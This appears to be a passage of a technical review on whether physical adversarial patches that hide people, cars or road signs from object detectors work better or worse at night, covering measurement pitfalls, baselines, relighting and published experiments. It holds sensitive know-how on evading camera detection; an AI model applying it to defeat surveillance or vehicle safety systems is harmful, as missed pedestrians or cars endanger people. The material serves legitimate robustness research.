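Some car cameras reduce clipping with two light detectors of different sensitivity in each pixel. In the same researchers' simulations, this kept a motorcyclist visible in the glare. Across the whole dataset, however, it raised the average precision for people only from 0.224 to 0.244 and did not raise it for cars. The sensor could therefore determine whether a patch in the glare of headlights keeps its pattern, but the effect would hardly show in an average over a whole dataset.

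### Coloured lamps and movement

A cell's colour in the image depends on the lamp as well as the ink. Old sodium street lamps emit almost only yellow-orange light. A blue cell reflects little of it and looks nearly as dark as a black one, while white and yellow cells look alike. Patterns that rely on hue lose that contrast, but differences in brightness under that lamp remain. White balance can amplify the blue channel, but this amplifies only noise if the lamp emits no blue light. White LED lamps cover most of the visible range, so they preserve much more of the contrast in hue.

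Digital colour changes are a poor substitute for a real coloured lamp. Schack and colleagues photographed a scene under coloured light and trained a small network to reproduce the pictures by adjusting the hue, brightness, contrast and saturation of an ordinary photograph. Even with all four adjustments, the match was poor. They had only 28 pictures, so a network trained on more might do better, but no adjustment of the whole picture can reproduce the difference between two inks that look the same under one lamp and different under another.

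Long exposures also blur fine detail when the patch moves. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 5 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second. Light and dark cells much narrower than that merge into an even grey along the direction of movement. Stripes parallel to the movement survive, and large blocks blur only at their edges. A camera can avoid the blur by using a short exposure and brightening the picture afterwards, but the review *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between sharp motion, low noise, and detail in the shadows and highlights.

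Goesele and colleagues calculate that at 50 lux, the light in a typical living room, noise or blur would severely degrade almost every picture from a camera on a moving person's head. The pavement directly under a street lamp gets only about 30 lux. A typical car camera would do better at the same light level because it is larger, and so would a surveillance camera on a wall because it doesn't move.

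### Will a patch work better or worse in the dark?

Whether a patch hides somebody depends on two quantities. The margin is the amount by which the person's confidence score exceeds the detector's threshold without a patch. The other quantity is the drop in the score when the person carries the patch. The patch succeeds if the drop is larger than the margin:

$$\Delta > s - \tau$$

where $\Delta$ is the drop, $s$ the score without the patch and $\tau$ the threshold. Darkness can shrink both sides of this inequality, which leads to two opposing predictions.

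The pattern-loss prediction is that patches get weaker at night because the camera no longer records the detail they depend on. In *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) split patches and ordinary image areas into six scales of detail and found much stronger variation in the patches at the five finest scales. When Schack and colleagues digitally blurred a scene, their patch affected the detections only if enough detail remained.

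However, daytime conditions already remove some of the finest detail. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, explain that distance and resizing mix neighbouring colours and weaken a patch. They made patches that withstand this better by grouping pixels into larger areas of one colour. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that noise removal can remove the larger blocks of colour in such patterns. A patch that works from several metres away by day probably relies on fairly coarse structure, so darkness may degrade it less than the pattern-loss prediction suggests.

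Poor light should make targets easier to hide because the detector is already less sure of them. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025) reports Faster R-CNN's scores for a person without a patch, filmed from many distances, heights and angles. The scores ranged from 0.99 to 1.0 by day and from 0.55 to 1.0 at night, and the lowest were mostly for a person standing side-on. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would still find the person in every position, but by only 0.05 in the worst one.

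Scores also fall in ordinary traffic. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) set a YOLOv8 detector's threshold so that it missed 20% of objects on clear days in BDD100K. With the same threshold, it missed 28% to 36% at night. Lowering the threshold brought the misses back down to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

But the margin does not always shrink. In the same single-person experiment, YOLOv3 was more confident about a person 10 metres away at night than in the afternoon. Its average score at the two lower camera heights was about 0.81 at night and 0.45 in the afternoon. *PaniCar* (2025) reports that four detectors remained confident about a car in the dark as long as its emergency lights were off. Researchers therefore need to check the thin-margin prediction for each detector and target, starting with the scores without a patch.

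A patch can also get weaker but succeed more often. Suppose a detector has a threshold of 0.5. By day, a person scores 0.95 without the patch, and the patch lowers the score by 0.40 to 0.55, so the detector still finds the person. At night, the same person scores 0.65 without the patch. The patch has lost half of its effect, but it still lowers the score by 0.20 to 0.45, so the detector misses the person. Success rates alone would suggest that the patch works better in the dark, so experiments need to report the drop in score as well.

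The predictions differ in several results that an experiment can measure:

| Measurement | Pattern loss dominates | Thin margin dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Of the people detected without a patch, the share that the patch hides | Falls as the light fades | Rises as the light fades |
| Patch of random noise, same size | At night, hides nearly as few people as the computed patch | Also hides more people at night than by day |
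| Coarse patch compared with a fine one | Coarse patch loses less of its effect at night | Both hide more people at night |
| Lower threshold at night, to restore the daytime margin | Patch hides even fewer people | Most of the increase disappears |

Such a test also needs a fixed or recorded exposure, because clipping can produce the same result as a thin margin. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), for example, printed patches became less effective as the light grew stronger. The detector may have had higher confidence in its targets in better light, but clipping may also have removed part of the pattern from the brightest pictures.

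## How can the effect of a patch be separated from the effect of darkness?

Separating the two effects requires at least two tests of the same object in the same light, one with the patch and one without it. When the tests take place at night, the detection rate without the patch is the clean night baseline.

### Why raw success rates mislead

The simplest attack success rate is the share of trials in which the detector misses an object that carries the patch. At night, this includes every trial in which the object is too dark to detect, so even a blank sheet of paper can have a high success rate.

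*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a patch that should leave a stop sign recognisable until somebody shines coloured light on it. One colour should make the detector mislabel the sign, and another should make it miss the sign. The tests took place at about 2 pm, 5 pm and 8 pm.

| | Recognised, no coloured light | Mislabelled in coloured light | Missed in coloured light | All three together |
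|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 97.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% |
| Twilight | 83.8% | 58.8% | 96.7% | 48.7% |
| Night | 7.0% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 3.6% |

At night, without any coloured light, the detector recognised the sign only 7.0% of the time, a miss rate of about 93%. With the coloured light, the miss rate was 73.1%, so that figure is not evidence of a strong attack. The light may even have helped the detector by making the sign easier to see.

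Jiang and colleagues define the two middle columns as counting only cases in which the detector also recognises the sign without coloured light. The night figures can't follow this definition, because no rate that did could be much above 7%, so they seem to be raw rates. The last column does follow it, and its figure drops to 3.6% at night.

Even the 7.0% was measured with the patch on the sign, so it is not a clean night baseline. If the detector had recognised a bare sign 90% of the time at 8 pm, the patch would have been hiding the sign in the dark without coloured light. If it had recognised the bare sign 8% of the time, darkness would explain nearly all the missed detections. Jiang and colleagues blame the patch's poor visibility at night, but we can't tell from their table which case is true.

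### Conditional attack success

A better measure leaves out the objects that the detector misses anyway. Conditional attack success is the share of objects detected without the patch that the detector loses when the patch is added in the same light:

$$\text{conditional attack success} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

where

- $a$ is the number of objects that the detector finds both with and without the patch;
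- $b$ is the number that it finds only without the patch.

The following example is invented. The same 100 objects appear by day and at night.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Detected without the patch | 95 | 60 |
| Detected with the patch | 40 | 24 |
| Raw miss rate with the patch | 60% | 76% |
| Objects lost to the patch | 55 | 36 |
| Conditional attack success | 58% | 60% |

The patch seems to work better at night when judged by the raw miss rate, but worse when judged by the number of objects lost. Conditional attack success barely changes, and with this few objects, chance alone could produce a difference of about 15 percentage points. The raw miss rate is still useful to a car maker, who needs to know how many pedestrians the car will miss for any reason, but it can't show how many of those misses the patch causes.

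For Jiang and colleagues' patch, the same calculation gives a much smaller drop from twilight to night than the raw success rates do. At twilight, all three conditions held in 48.7% of cases and the detector recognised the sign without coloured light in 83.8%, so the switch worked in about 58% of the cases where it could have worked. At night, the corresponding rates were 3.6% and 7.0%, so it worked in about 51%. Most of the apparent collapse at night therefore comes from the detector's poorer recognition of the sign without coloured light. This estimate is rough because the night figure depends on very few successful recognitions.

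The invented example assumes that every object detected with the patch is also detected without it. If $c$ objects were detected only with the patch, the totals would understate the losses by $c$. For instance, if 6 of the 24 objects detected at night with the patch were missed without it, the detector would have kept only 18 of the original 60, and conditional attack success would be 70% instead of 60%.

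This happens in practice. *REAP*, by Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, is a benchmark that digitally adds patches to photographs of real road signs and calculates attack success sign by sign with the formula above. The table shows its results for the smallest patch, along with the rate that the totals alone would give. "Hardened" detectors were trained on images with patches.

| Detector | Missed without patch | Missed with patch | Attack success, sign by sign | Attack success, from totals |
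|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2% | 50.5% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Hardened Faster R-CNN | 17.4% | 18.7% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Hardened DINO | 6.1% | 1.1% | 0.1% | −5.3% |

The shortcut is accurate enough for the ordinary detector. The hardened DINO, a transformer detector, missed fewer signs with the patch than without it, so the totals give a negative success rate. These figures are averages over sign classes, which may explain some of the smaller differences. A night test should therefore record the result for each object as well as the totals.

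Conditional attack success covers different objects by day and at night. The 60 objects that a detector still finds in the dark are probably the nearest and best lit. They may be harder to hide than the average object, which would make the patch look weaker at night. Researchers can reduce this bias by comparing only objects that the detector finds without the patch in both kinds of light, or by reporting results for each distance separately, but neither method removes the thin-margin effect.

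Some digital tests, including those by Bagley and colleagues and Thys and colleagues, already use the detector's own output on the clean photographs as the ground truth. On night photographs, this would exclude from the calculation the objects that darkness hides. But it would also hide the difference between a detector that finds 60 people without a patch and one that finds 95, so that real baseline has to be reported next to the score.

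When a paper leaves out the baseline, its other results can sometimes put a limit on it. *MotionPatch* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports detection rates for a pedestrian filmed walking in various adversarial patterns, but not in ordinary clothes. The detector found the pedestrian in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% at night with the paper's own pattern, and in 94.1% and 80.3% with the least effective one. If the least effective pattern did not help the detector, a pedestrian in ordinary clothes would have been detected at least that often. The share of detections removed by the paper's own pattern, calculated from the totals, would then be at least 92% by day and between 68% and 75% at night. The pattern was therefore probably less effective at night, though the night video was filmed at close range, so distance may have differed along with the light.

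### Blank, grey and random patches

A plain grey or black control patch, with the same size and position as the adversarial patch, measures how far a detector's score falls just because part of the object is covered. A control patch of random noise also includes the effect of a busy pattern that hasn't been optimised.

How much random noise alone lowers the AP depends on the detector. In Bagley and colleagues' digital test, noise lowered the AP from 100 to 92.23 for YOLOv2 and to 77.68 for DETR. One of their computed patches lowered it to 22.23 for YOLOv2 and 48.89 for DETR. Noise therefore accounts for about a tenth of the total drop for YOLOv2 and more than two fifths for DETR. Part of this difference arises because they computed the patch on YOLOv2.

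Noise can do even more damage when it covers a whole object. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan et al., 2024) compared patterns on cars in a driving simulator. Random noise cut Faster R-CNN's mAP from 0.772 to 0.375, and four of the eight attack patterns reduced it less. Some of the eight were designed to mislead systems that estimate distance, which partly explains the weak results. Even so, all eight would have looked effective if they had been compared only with clean cars.

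Plain-coloured patches usually have much less effect than computed ones. In a real-world test in *CDUPatch* (2025), single-colour patches succeeded in 5.2% to 10.9% of cases against a detector for infrared images, and less often in visible light. The computed patch succeeded in more than 70% of cases in both. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, found that grey patches lowered a YOLOv10 model's AP for people from 0.59 to 0.52. They then used 0.52 as the baseline for every computed patch, so that the effect of covering people did not count towards the attack.

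Bayer and colleagues used eleven shades of grey, and the shade made almost no difference. The shade could matter much more with real paper at night. A black sheet may disappear against dark clothes, while a white one may clip in headlights or make the camera darken the rest of the picture. The fairest plain control is probably a grey that reflects as much light overall as the computed patch.

Using a grey sheet as a control can change the conclusion. Suppose that in the invented example, the detector finds 90 objects by day and 45 at night when they carry the grey sheet, compared with 40 and 24 when they carry the computed patch. The patch then hides 56% of the objects that remain visible with the grey sheet by day and 47% at night, so its pattern is less effective at night. Conditional attack success was about the same in both kinds of light because some of the success at night came from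 covering objects that the detector could barely find.

### Measuring the light and the camera

Experimenters also have to record how dark it was. The time alone is not enough, because "around 8 pm" could mean daylight in a northern summer or complete darkness in winter. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* numbers its five light levels from 1 to 5, which gives their order but does not show whether level 1 is a dim office or an unlit road. Only a reading in lux allows a comparison with another experiment. The meter should be at the patch and face the same way, because light from a street lamp falls mostly downwards and a reading taken flat on the ground can be very different. The type of lamp should also be recorded, since lux does not describe colour.

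Researchers need to record the camera's exposure time, gain and aperture for every picture. With automatic exposure, a bright patch may change these settings, so pictures with and without it may differ in more than the patch. Fixing the exposure prevents this, but real cameras adjust themselves, so a complete test would include both fixed and automatic exposure. Jiang and colleagues tried three cameras and got similar success rates, from 48.7% to 54.4%. However, all four figures for the first camera are identical to those from their twilight test, so the comparison probably doesn't show how cameras affect the results in the dark.

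Repeated runs matter more than large numbers of frames. In Jiang and colleagues' driving tests, a small vehicle approached the patch from 15 metres away at 5 metres per second. Each approach lasts at most three seconds and gives up to 90 frames, but neighbouring frames show almost the same view, and a passing car's headlights can affect dozens of them at once. Jiang and colleagues made five runs, and the variation between runs shows how reliable the average is. The physical test in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* has the opposite limitation. Its 540 frames cover 30 patches, which leaves fewer than four frames per patch at each light level, spread over several distances and angles.

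The order of the runs can also bias the result. Outdoor light fades quickly at dusk, so filming all the bare objects first and all the patches afterwards puts the patches in weaker light. Alternating between the bare object, the control and the patch avoids this.

Bagley and colleagues' laboratory method solves many of these problems, but it would need changes for night tests. They fixed a screen to life-sized cardboard figures and showed one patch after another on it, in exactly the same position and under controlled light. A screen produces its own light, so it stays bright when the room gets dark, while a paper patch would darken along with the figure. The experimenter would have to dim the screen until it matched a sheet of paper beside it, or use printed patches instead.

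### Pasting patches into night photographs

Digital tests have a worse version of the same problem. A patch pasted into a night photograph keeps the full brightness of the original file. Suppose a white shirt in the photograph has a pixel value of 60 out of 255, and the white parts of the patch have a value of 255. Under a typical tone curve, the patch appears to receive about 24 times as much light as the person wearing it. The pasted patch also has no noise, motion blur or glare. These differences will probably make the attack look stronger than it is.

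Relighting adjusts the patch to its surroundings. In REAP, each of 14,651 road signs has its own adjustment:

$$P_{\text{relit}} = \alpha P + \beta$$

where

- $P$ is the original value of a patch pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white;
- $\beta$ is the brightness of the sign's dark parts, taken as the value that 20% of its pixels fall below;
- $\alpha$ is the sign's contrast, the difference between $\beta$ and the value that 80% of its pixels fall below.

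If those two values are 0.10 and 0.85 on a sunny sign, black parts of the patch become 0.10 and white parts 0.85. On a dim sign where they are 0.05 and 0.25, the whole patch has to fit within that narrower range.

To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed eleven real signs with and without a printed patch, in four scenes with different lighting, for a total of 44 pairs of pictures. They then added the patch digitally to the pictures without one and compared the results with the real photographs of the patch. The typical error was 0.110 on the scale from 0 to 1, the lowest of the eight relighting methods they tried. That error is modest for a sunlit patch, but it would be more than half the brightness range of the dim patch in the example.

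Without relighting, attack success rose by 23 percentage points for the detector YOLOF and by 14 for Faster R-CNN. Relighting affected the results more than getting the patch's angle right. Hingun and colleagues also tested patches on a simpler benchmark, which pasted artificial signs onto photographs. Without a patch, Faster R-CNN missed about 20% of signs on both benchmarks, but the smallest patch succeeded on 73.1% of the artificial signs and only 39.2% of the real ones.

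REAP's method would need changes for night images. It doesn't add noise, and it uses the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for red, green and blue, so it can't reproduce the tint of a street lamp. Retroreflection causes a more serious error. A sign shines in headlights but an ordinary printed patch on it does not, so matching the patch to the sign's brightness would make the patch too bright. Training methods that relight patches while computing them face similar difficulties.

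### What simulators can control

A simulator avoids pasting because it places the pattern on a virtual object and then calculates how light falls on both. In PADetBench, Lian and colleagues use CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine. The user can set the weather, the position of the sun over 24 hours, the shadows, and the camera's distance and angle. They render the same scenes with clean objects, random noise and each attack pattern (7,200 images per pattern), which matches conditions more closely than any outdoor experiment can.

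They define attack success as

$$1 - \frac{M_{\text{attack}}}{M_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $M$ is a detection score with and without the attack. If the score is recall, this is conditional attack success calculated from totals, so it depends on the same assumption that no object is detected only with the pattern. The assumption fails here too, since some patterns intended to hide people had negative success rates. Lian and colleagues suggest that the eye-catching patterns drew the detector's attention to the person.

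PADetBench has the tools for a controlled night test, but its published results don't isolate the effect of night. Its weather experiment gives one score for all conditions, and the test was too easy to reveal much, since YOLOv8 detected every car for seven of the eight attack patterns. In another comparison, Lian and colleagues removed rain, snow, fog, night and distant cars, and several attacks became more effective against YOLOv7. They removed all of these at once, so it is unknown how much of the change came from removing night scenes.

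A separate night test would have to measure both the clean and the attack scores at each sun position, with street lamps and headlights switched on after dark. It would also need a realistic camera model, because game engines do not simulate photon counts and their images therefore have no shot noise. Liu, Shah and Wandell's simulation of night driving models the lens and sensor, and adding a similar step to PADetBench would let researchers vary light and noise separately.

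## Do printed patches work better or worse in the dark?

Printed patches seem to work best in moderate light. Strong light weakened them in several experiments, and weak light did too in the two experiments closest to night conditions. The evidence about darkness is limited, because only one of these experiments took place outdoors at night, and it had a single pedestrian and no reading in lux.

### A pedestrian filmed by day and at night

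Wang and colleagues ran YOLOv5 on their videos of a walking pedestrian who wore MotionPatch or patterns from earlier attacks. T-SEA is a patch designed to work on detectors other than the one used to compute it. AdvReal's designers computed it on 3D models of pedestrians.

| Pattern | Pedestrian detected by day | Pedestrian detected at night |
|---|---|---|
| MotionPatch | 7.5% of frames | 25.4% |
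| T-SEA | More than 20% | 55.7% |
| AdvReal | 94.1% | 80.3% |

The detector found the pedestrian wearing MotionPatch more than three times as often at night as by day, but found the one wearing AdvReal less often at night. Darkness can explain both changes, because it degrades the pattern and also makes the pedestrian harder to detect. MotionPatch hid the pedestrian very well by day, so degrading the pattern could make a large difference. AdvReal can have hidden the pedestrian in at most 6% of daytime frames, so degrading it made little difference, and the pedestrian became harder to detect. The gap in detection rates between the two patterns shrank from 87 percentage points by day to 55 at night, as one would expect if noise makes different patterns look more alike.

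The missing clean night baseline makes AdvReal's effect at night harder to judge than that of MotionPatch or T-SEA. If AdvReal did not help the detector, the baseline lies between 80.3% and 100%. Anywhere in that range, MotionPatch was weaker at night than by day, and T-SEA removed 31% to 44% of detections. AdvReal's effect at night could be anything from none, if the baseline was 80.3%, to hiding the pedestrian in a fifth of the frames, if it was 100%, which would be more than by day.

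The close range of the night video may explain part of MotionPatch's decline. In Wang and colleagues' digital tests, the pattern's success rate was close to 100% at 25 metres but 85% overall against the same detector, so it may work less well on a nearby pedestrian in any light. However, they computed MotionPatch with a model of night lighting, and a pattern designed only for daylight might decline more at night.

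### Dimming a room

An indoor experiment can control the light much better. Schack and colleagues set up a still scene with household objects and a picture of a person, and varied the light from 4 to 61 lux. The lower end is about as dark as a residential street at night. They fixed the camera's exposure so that its image looked natural at about 15 lux, and tested two printed patches. One was placed apart from the objects and was meant to suppress every detection in the scene. The other overlapped a single object and was meant to hide only that object.

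Dimming the room had no significant effect on the separate patch, possibly because the pictures did not get very dark. Under a typical tone curve, cutting the light from 15 to 4 lux lowers pixel values by only about 45%. The measurements are consistent with this: the light varied fifteenfold over the whole experiment, but the brightness calculated from the pictures varied less than fourfold. Schack and colleagues made this patch with Lee and Kolter's method, which randomly changes the brightness during training and probably covered pictures as dark as the dimmest ones taken in the room.

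The overlapping patch, tested on YOLOv5, gave a different result. The table shows the detector's average confidence in four of the objects. Lower confidence means the patch worked better.

| Light | Person | Bottle | Plant | Tennis racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, no patch | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.814 | 0.915 |
| 4 lux, with patch | 0.625 | 0.367 | 0.500 | Not given |
| 6 lux, with patch | 0.541 | 0.258 | 0.498 | 0 |
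| 10 lux, with patch | 0.404 | 0.067 | 0.504 | 0.060 |
| 15 lux, with patch | 0.162 | 0 | 0.523 | 0.377 |
| 35 lux, with patch | 0.043 | 0 | 0.528 | 0.700 |
| 61 lux, with patch | 0.009 | 0 | 0.378 | 0.710 |

For the person and the bottle, the patch was clearly weaker in dim light. The paper gives scores without the patch only in normal light, but the result at the dim end still holds. If the unpatched person would have scored 0.704 at 4 lux, as in normal light, the patch lowered the score by only 0.08, compared with 0.54 at 15 lux. If dim light had already lowered the unpatched score, the patch did even less. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have found the person at 4 and 6 lux but missed the person in brighter light, so the patch also failed more often in dim light.

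The person's score of 0.009 at the bright end, 61 lux, is harder to interpret. It may mean that the patch worked extremely well, or that the picture of the person was overexposed and hard to recognise anyway. Schack and colleagues suggest that this patch suffered less from clipping because it had no bright spots of light on it.

The tennis racket shows the opposite trend. At 6 lux the detector did not find the racket at all, but without a picture of the bare racket in the same light, we cannot tell whether the patch hid it or a thin racket is too hard to make out in such weak light. The plant's score hardly changed between 4 and 45 lux, so the effect of dim light varied even between objects in the same room.

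### Comparing two bulbs

Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) used better controls in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, but their result is still puzzling. They photographed a green vase without a patch, with a blank piece of white paper and with three computed patches. They lit it with a halogen bulb of 390 lumens and an LED bulb of 450 lumens (lumens measure a bulb's total output of light). They fixed the exposure, white balance and focus, and put each patch on a clear sheet between the camera and the vase, at five distances from the vase and in two positions. They ran YOLOv2 on 500 frames for every arrangement.

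The table leaves out the shortest distance, where the detector never detected the bare vase under the LED bulb but usually detected it when a patch was present. The percentages combine the other four distances and both positions.

| On the clear sheet | Vase detected, halogen | Vase detected, LED |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 100% |
| Blank white paper | 20% | 64% |
| First computed patch | 6% | 44% |
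| Second computed patch | 5% | 47% |
| Third computed patch | 35% | 76% |

Every patch, and even blank paper, hid the vase more often under the weaker halogen bulb than under the brighter LED. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero had predicted the opposite for the computed patches. The drop in the baseline detection rate from 100% to 85% explains only a small part of the difference. Compared with blank paper, the first computed patch reduced detections by 72% under the halogen bulb and 32% under the LED, so its pattern also had a larger effect under the weaker bulb. The third patch hid the vase less often than blank paper under both bulbs.

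This result does not show that patches work better in the dark. The two bulbs differ by only 15% in output, while day and night differ by a factor of thousands. The bulbs probably also differ in colour and in how they spread their light, and with a fixed white balance the camera would not have corrected for colour. The 500 frames of a still scene are nearly identical, and in many arrangements the detector found the vase in either all of them or none, so each percentage with a patch depends on eight arrangements, not on 4,000 independent trials. The experiment does show that a small change of lamp can greatly change a patch's success rate, which is a warning for anyone who compares a day test with a night test under a different light source.

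### Coloured light

The effect of coloured light is easier to see in Schack and colleagues' experiment, where they changed the colour of a single lamp in a room. The separate patch failed at every hue from light blue to magenta. The detector itself performed consistently under every colour, so the light seems to have affected the patch and not the objects around it. Under one colour, the detector's mAP was 0.4 in the real scene and 0.14 in the closest digital copy they could make. A purely digital test would therefore have made the patch look much stronger than it was.

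The overlapping patch was also weak under magenta, red and orange light. This could matter on streets with old sodium lamps, although a sodium lamp emits almost only one wavelength while an orange LED mixes several, so they affect printed colours differently. The measurements in this part of the hue range are also erratic. When the lamp's hue moved from 42 to 43 degrees on the colour wheel, a barely visible change, the person's score fell from 0.600 to 0.314 and the bottle's from 0.348 to 0. Something other than hue must have changed too. Schack and colleagues note that the lamp also altered the scene's brightness.

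In *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, Shao (2023) shifted the colour of a digital patch by adding a constant to its pixel values, and the patch's success rate changed only from 89.4% to 90.8%. This does not contradict the previous finding, because adding a constant preserves the differences between neighbouring cells, while a coloured lamp can make two different inks look the same.

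### Sunlight and shade

The indoor results are clearer at the bright end of the range. When the image began to clip, the separate patch in Schack and colleagues' room lost its effect completely, and the detector's mAP rose to its level without a patch. The digital version of the patch kept working across the whole brightness range, so a digital test would have missed this failure.

Outdoors, moderate shade does not seem to make a printed patch less effective. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) report results for cars with printed patches on their roofs, filmed from about 40 metres above a street. They divide the detector's average objectness score with the patch by the average without it, so a lower ratio means a stronger patch. One parked car had a ratio of 0.251 in the sun and 0.255 in the shade, and another had 0.285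 in the sun and 0.197 in the shade.

In a car park filmed from a drone, the ratios were 0.509 and 0.746 for two cars in the sun and 0.208 for one in the shade. Each ratio comes from a different car, so the car's colour may explain the difference. Woo and Lee credit all these physical results to an earlier study, so their paper does not independently confirm them. The results are also weak evidence about darkness, because a shaded street on a clear day still gets thousands of times more light than a residential street at night.

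Patches on electronic screens fail in sunlight for another reason. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) attached screens to a car and changed the displayed patches as the camera moved around it. They counted a frame as a success if YOLOv2 did not detect a car, even if it detected a truck instead. Each of their three attacks computed patches by minimising a different score.

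| Score the attack minimised | Success in an underground car park | Success outdoors at noon in sunshine |
|---|---|---|
| Objectness | 40% | 15% |
| "Car" score | 41.3% | 21.6% |
| Product of the two | 80% | 23.2% |

Hoory and colleagues do not report how often the detector missed the car in sunshine when the screens showed no patch. This matters little for the outdoor figures, because any frames in which the detector would have missed the car anyway already count as successes. The patches therefore caused misses in at most 15% to 23% of frames.

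A patch shown on a screen loses contrast in bright light because reflected light adds equally to its white and black areas. Suppose the white areas emit 250 candelas per square metre (the usual unit of screen brightness), the black areas emit 0.25, and the surface scatters back 1% of the light that falls on it. In a car park at 50 lux, the reflection adds about 0.16 to both, and the contrast ratio is still about 600 to 1. In sunlight of 50,000 lux, it adds about 160, and the ratio falls to 2.6 to 1. Direct glare from the sun lowers the ratio further. A paper patch keeps the same contrast ratio because its light and dark areas brighten by the same factor.

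Screens should therefore keep their contrast at night, when paper gets dimmer. But a bright screen on a dark street may saturate the camera, as a printed patch can in a headlight beam. Hoory and colleagues tested only in the car park and in midday sun, so their results do not show which effect is larger.

Chahe, Wang and colleagues (2023) had more success with screens outdoors. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, they put a small screen on a robot car and tried to make a second robot car's detector label ordinary traffic signs as stop signs. Indoors, patches that changed with distance succeeded in 18% to 40% of frames, depending on the sign, compared with none when the screen was blank. The same patches still worked outdoors at different times of day, although the researchers saw room for improvement in very harsh light. They give example pictures and plots for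 the outdoor tests but no success rates, so we can't tell how much less effective the patches were outdoors.

Printed patches succeeded in only 1% to 3% of frames in the same indoor test. Chahe and colleagues blame the limited range of colours that a printer can produce. Brightness may be another reason, since a screen in an ordinary room usually looks several times brighter than white paper next to it. If so, the difference between paper and screens would be larger on a dark street, at least until the screen is overexposed in the camera image.

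Their results also show that such a patch is sensitive to how the camera records it. They normally trained the patches with a small network that imitates how the screen's colours and contrast look through the camera. Patches trained without that network worked in simulation, but their success rate on the real screen fell to zero.

### Losing contrast and detail together

Poor light reduces contrast, adds noise and blurs detail in a camera's images, all at the same time. Shao's digital experiments help separate these changes. Shao computed patches that used only part of the normal brightness range and pasted them into 1,000 photographs. An attack succeeded if an image classifier gave the label Shao had chosen.

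| Range of brightness in the patch | Unaltered | With random colour errors of up to 20% | Slightly blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 89.4% | 83.3% | 47.8% |
| 35% of full | 89.5% | 67.2% | 22.7% |
| 24% of full | 74.2% | 27.3% | 10.1% |

Losing almost two thirds of the brightness range made no difference by itself, but it made the patch much less effective when combined with random errors or blur. Random errors reduced the score of a patch with the full range by only 6 percentage points, compared with 47 for the patch with the narrowest range. This fits the argument that whether a pattern still works depends much more on its contrast relative to the noise than on brightness alone.

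The comparison with night photographs is only approximate. Shao's method pushed the patches towards white, so they were pale, whereas patches photographed at night are dark. It also computed each patch for its narrow range. An ordinary patch loses contrast only when the camera records it, and its pattern isn't designed to compensate, so it would probably do worse with so little contrast. And the target was a classifier, which may be easier to mislead than a detector.

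For detectors, the closest digital evidence comes from Woo and Lee's own experiments with aerial photographs. They pasted a patch onto each car and then altered the whole picture, so the patch and its surroundings changed together. They chose the effect at random from seven options: brightening, darkening, snow, rain, fog, autumn colours or no change.

| Patch on the car | mAP, original pictures | mAP, altered pictures | Share of mAP lost, original | Share of mAP lost, altered |
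|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.562 | 0.342 | | |
| Random | 0.200 | 0.165 | 64% | 52% |
| Computed | 0.060 | 0.071 | 89% | 79% |

The random patch removed a smaller share of the detector's mAP in the altered pictures than in the originals. The mAP with that patch was lower in the altered pictures because the detector was already doing much worse in them without a patch. The computed patch also became somewhat less effective. Only two of the seven effects, darkening and rain, reduce the light, and darkening a finished picture does not add the noise of a real night photograph. The result is therefore weak evidence about darkness, though it agrees with the result for the filmed pedestrian.

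### Which prediction do the results support?

In weak light, the results mostly support the pattern-loss prediction. If the estimates from totals are right, MotionPatch's conditional attack success fell from at least 92% to at most 75% at night. Schack and colleagues' overlapping patch also had less effect on the person and the bottle at 4 lux than at 15 lux. Knowing the missing baselines would be unlikely to reverse either result.

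The thin-margin prediction has less support. In Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's results, the detector missed the bare vase more often under the weaker halogen bulb, and even white paper hid it better, as the prediction implies. But when the detector did find the bare vase at the four longer distances, its average confidence was at most 0.06 lower under the halogen bulb than under the LED, and at one distance it was slightly higher. This difference is small compared with the fall in detections with white paper, from 64% to 20%, so the colour or direction of the light may have mattered more. The tennis racket and the pedestrian in AdvReal could also be examples of a thin margin, but there is no clean baseline, so darkness alone could equally have hidden them.

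Both effects may well occur together. A strong patch would then lose part of its effect in the dark, while a weak one might start to succeed because the detector already nearly misses the object. This would explain why the detection rates for the different patterns in the filmed test were closer together at night. However, that test used only one pedestrian and a few patterns, and detection rates alone don't show how much each pattern lowered the detector's score.

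These experiments leave out several other tests that could separate the two predictions. None compares a computed patch with random noise at night, compares coarse patterns with fine ones in the dark, or repeats a night test with a lower threshold. None reports a patch's results separately for the day and night images of a driving dataset. BDD100K already has the labels for this last test, so researchers could run it on thousands of pedestrians without filming anything, as long as they relit the patches and added realistic noise.

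Strong light weakens patches for a different reason. In clipped pictures and on sunlit screens, patches failed because too much light kept the camera from capturing the pattern, so these failures fit neither prediction about darkness. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found the same trend over its five numbered light levels. A test that compares only bright sun with night could therefore show little difference and miss a peak in between.

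A patch that gets weaker at night can still be dangerous. In MotionPatch, the detector missed the pedestrian in about 75% of night frames, compared with 92.5% by day, an improvement that may make little difference when a car is approaching the pedestrian.

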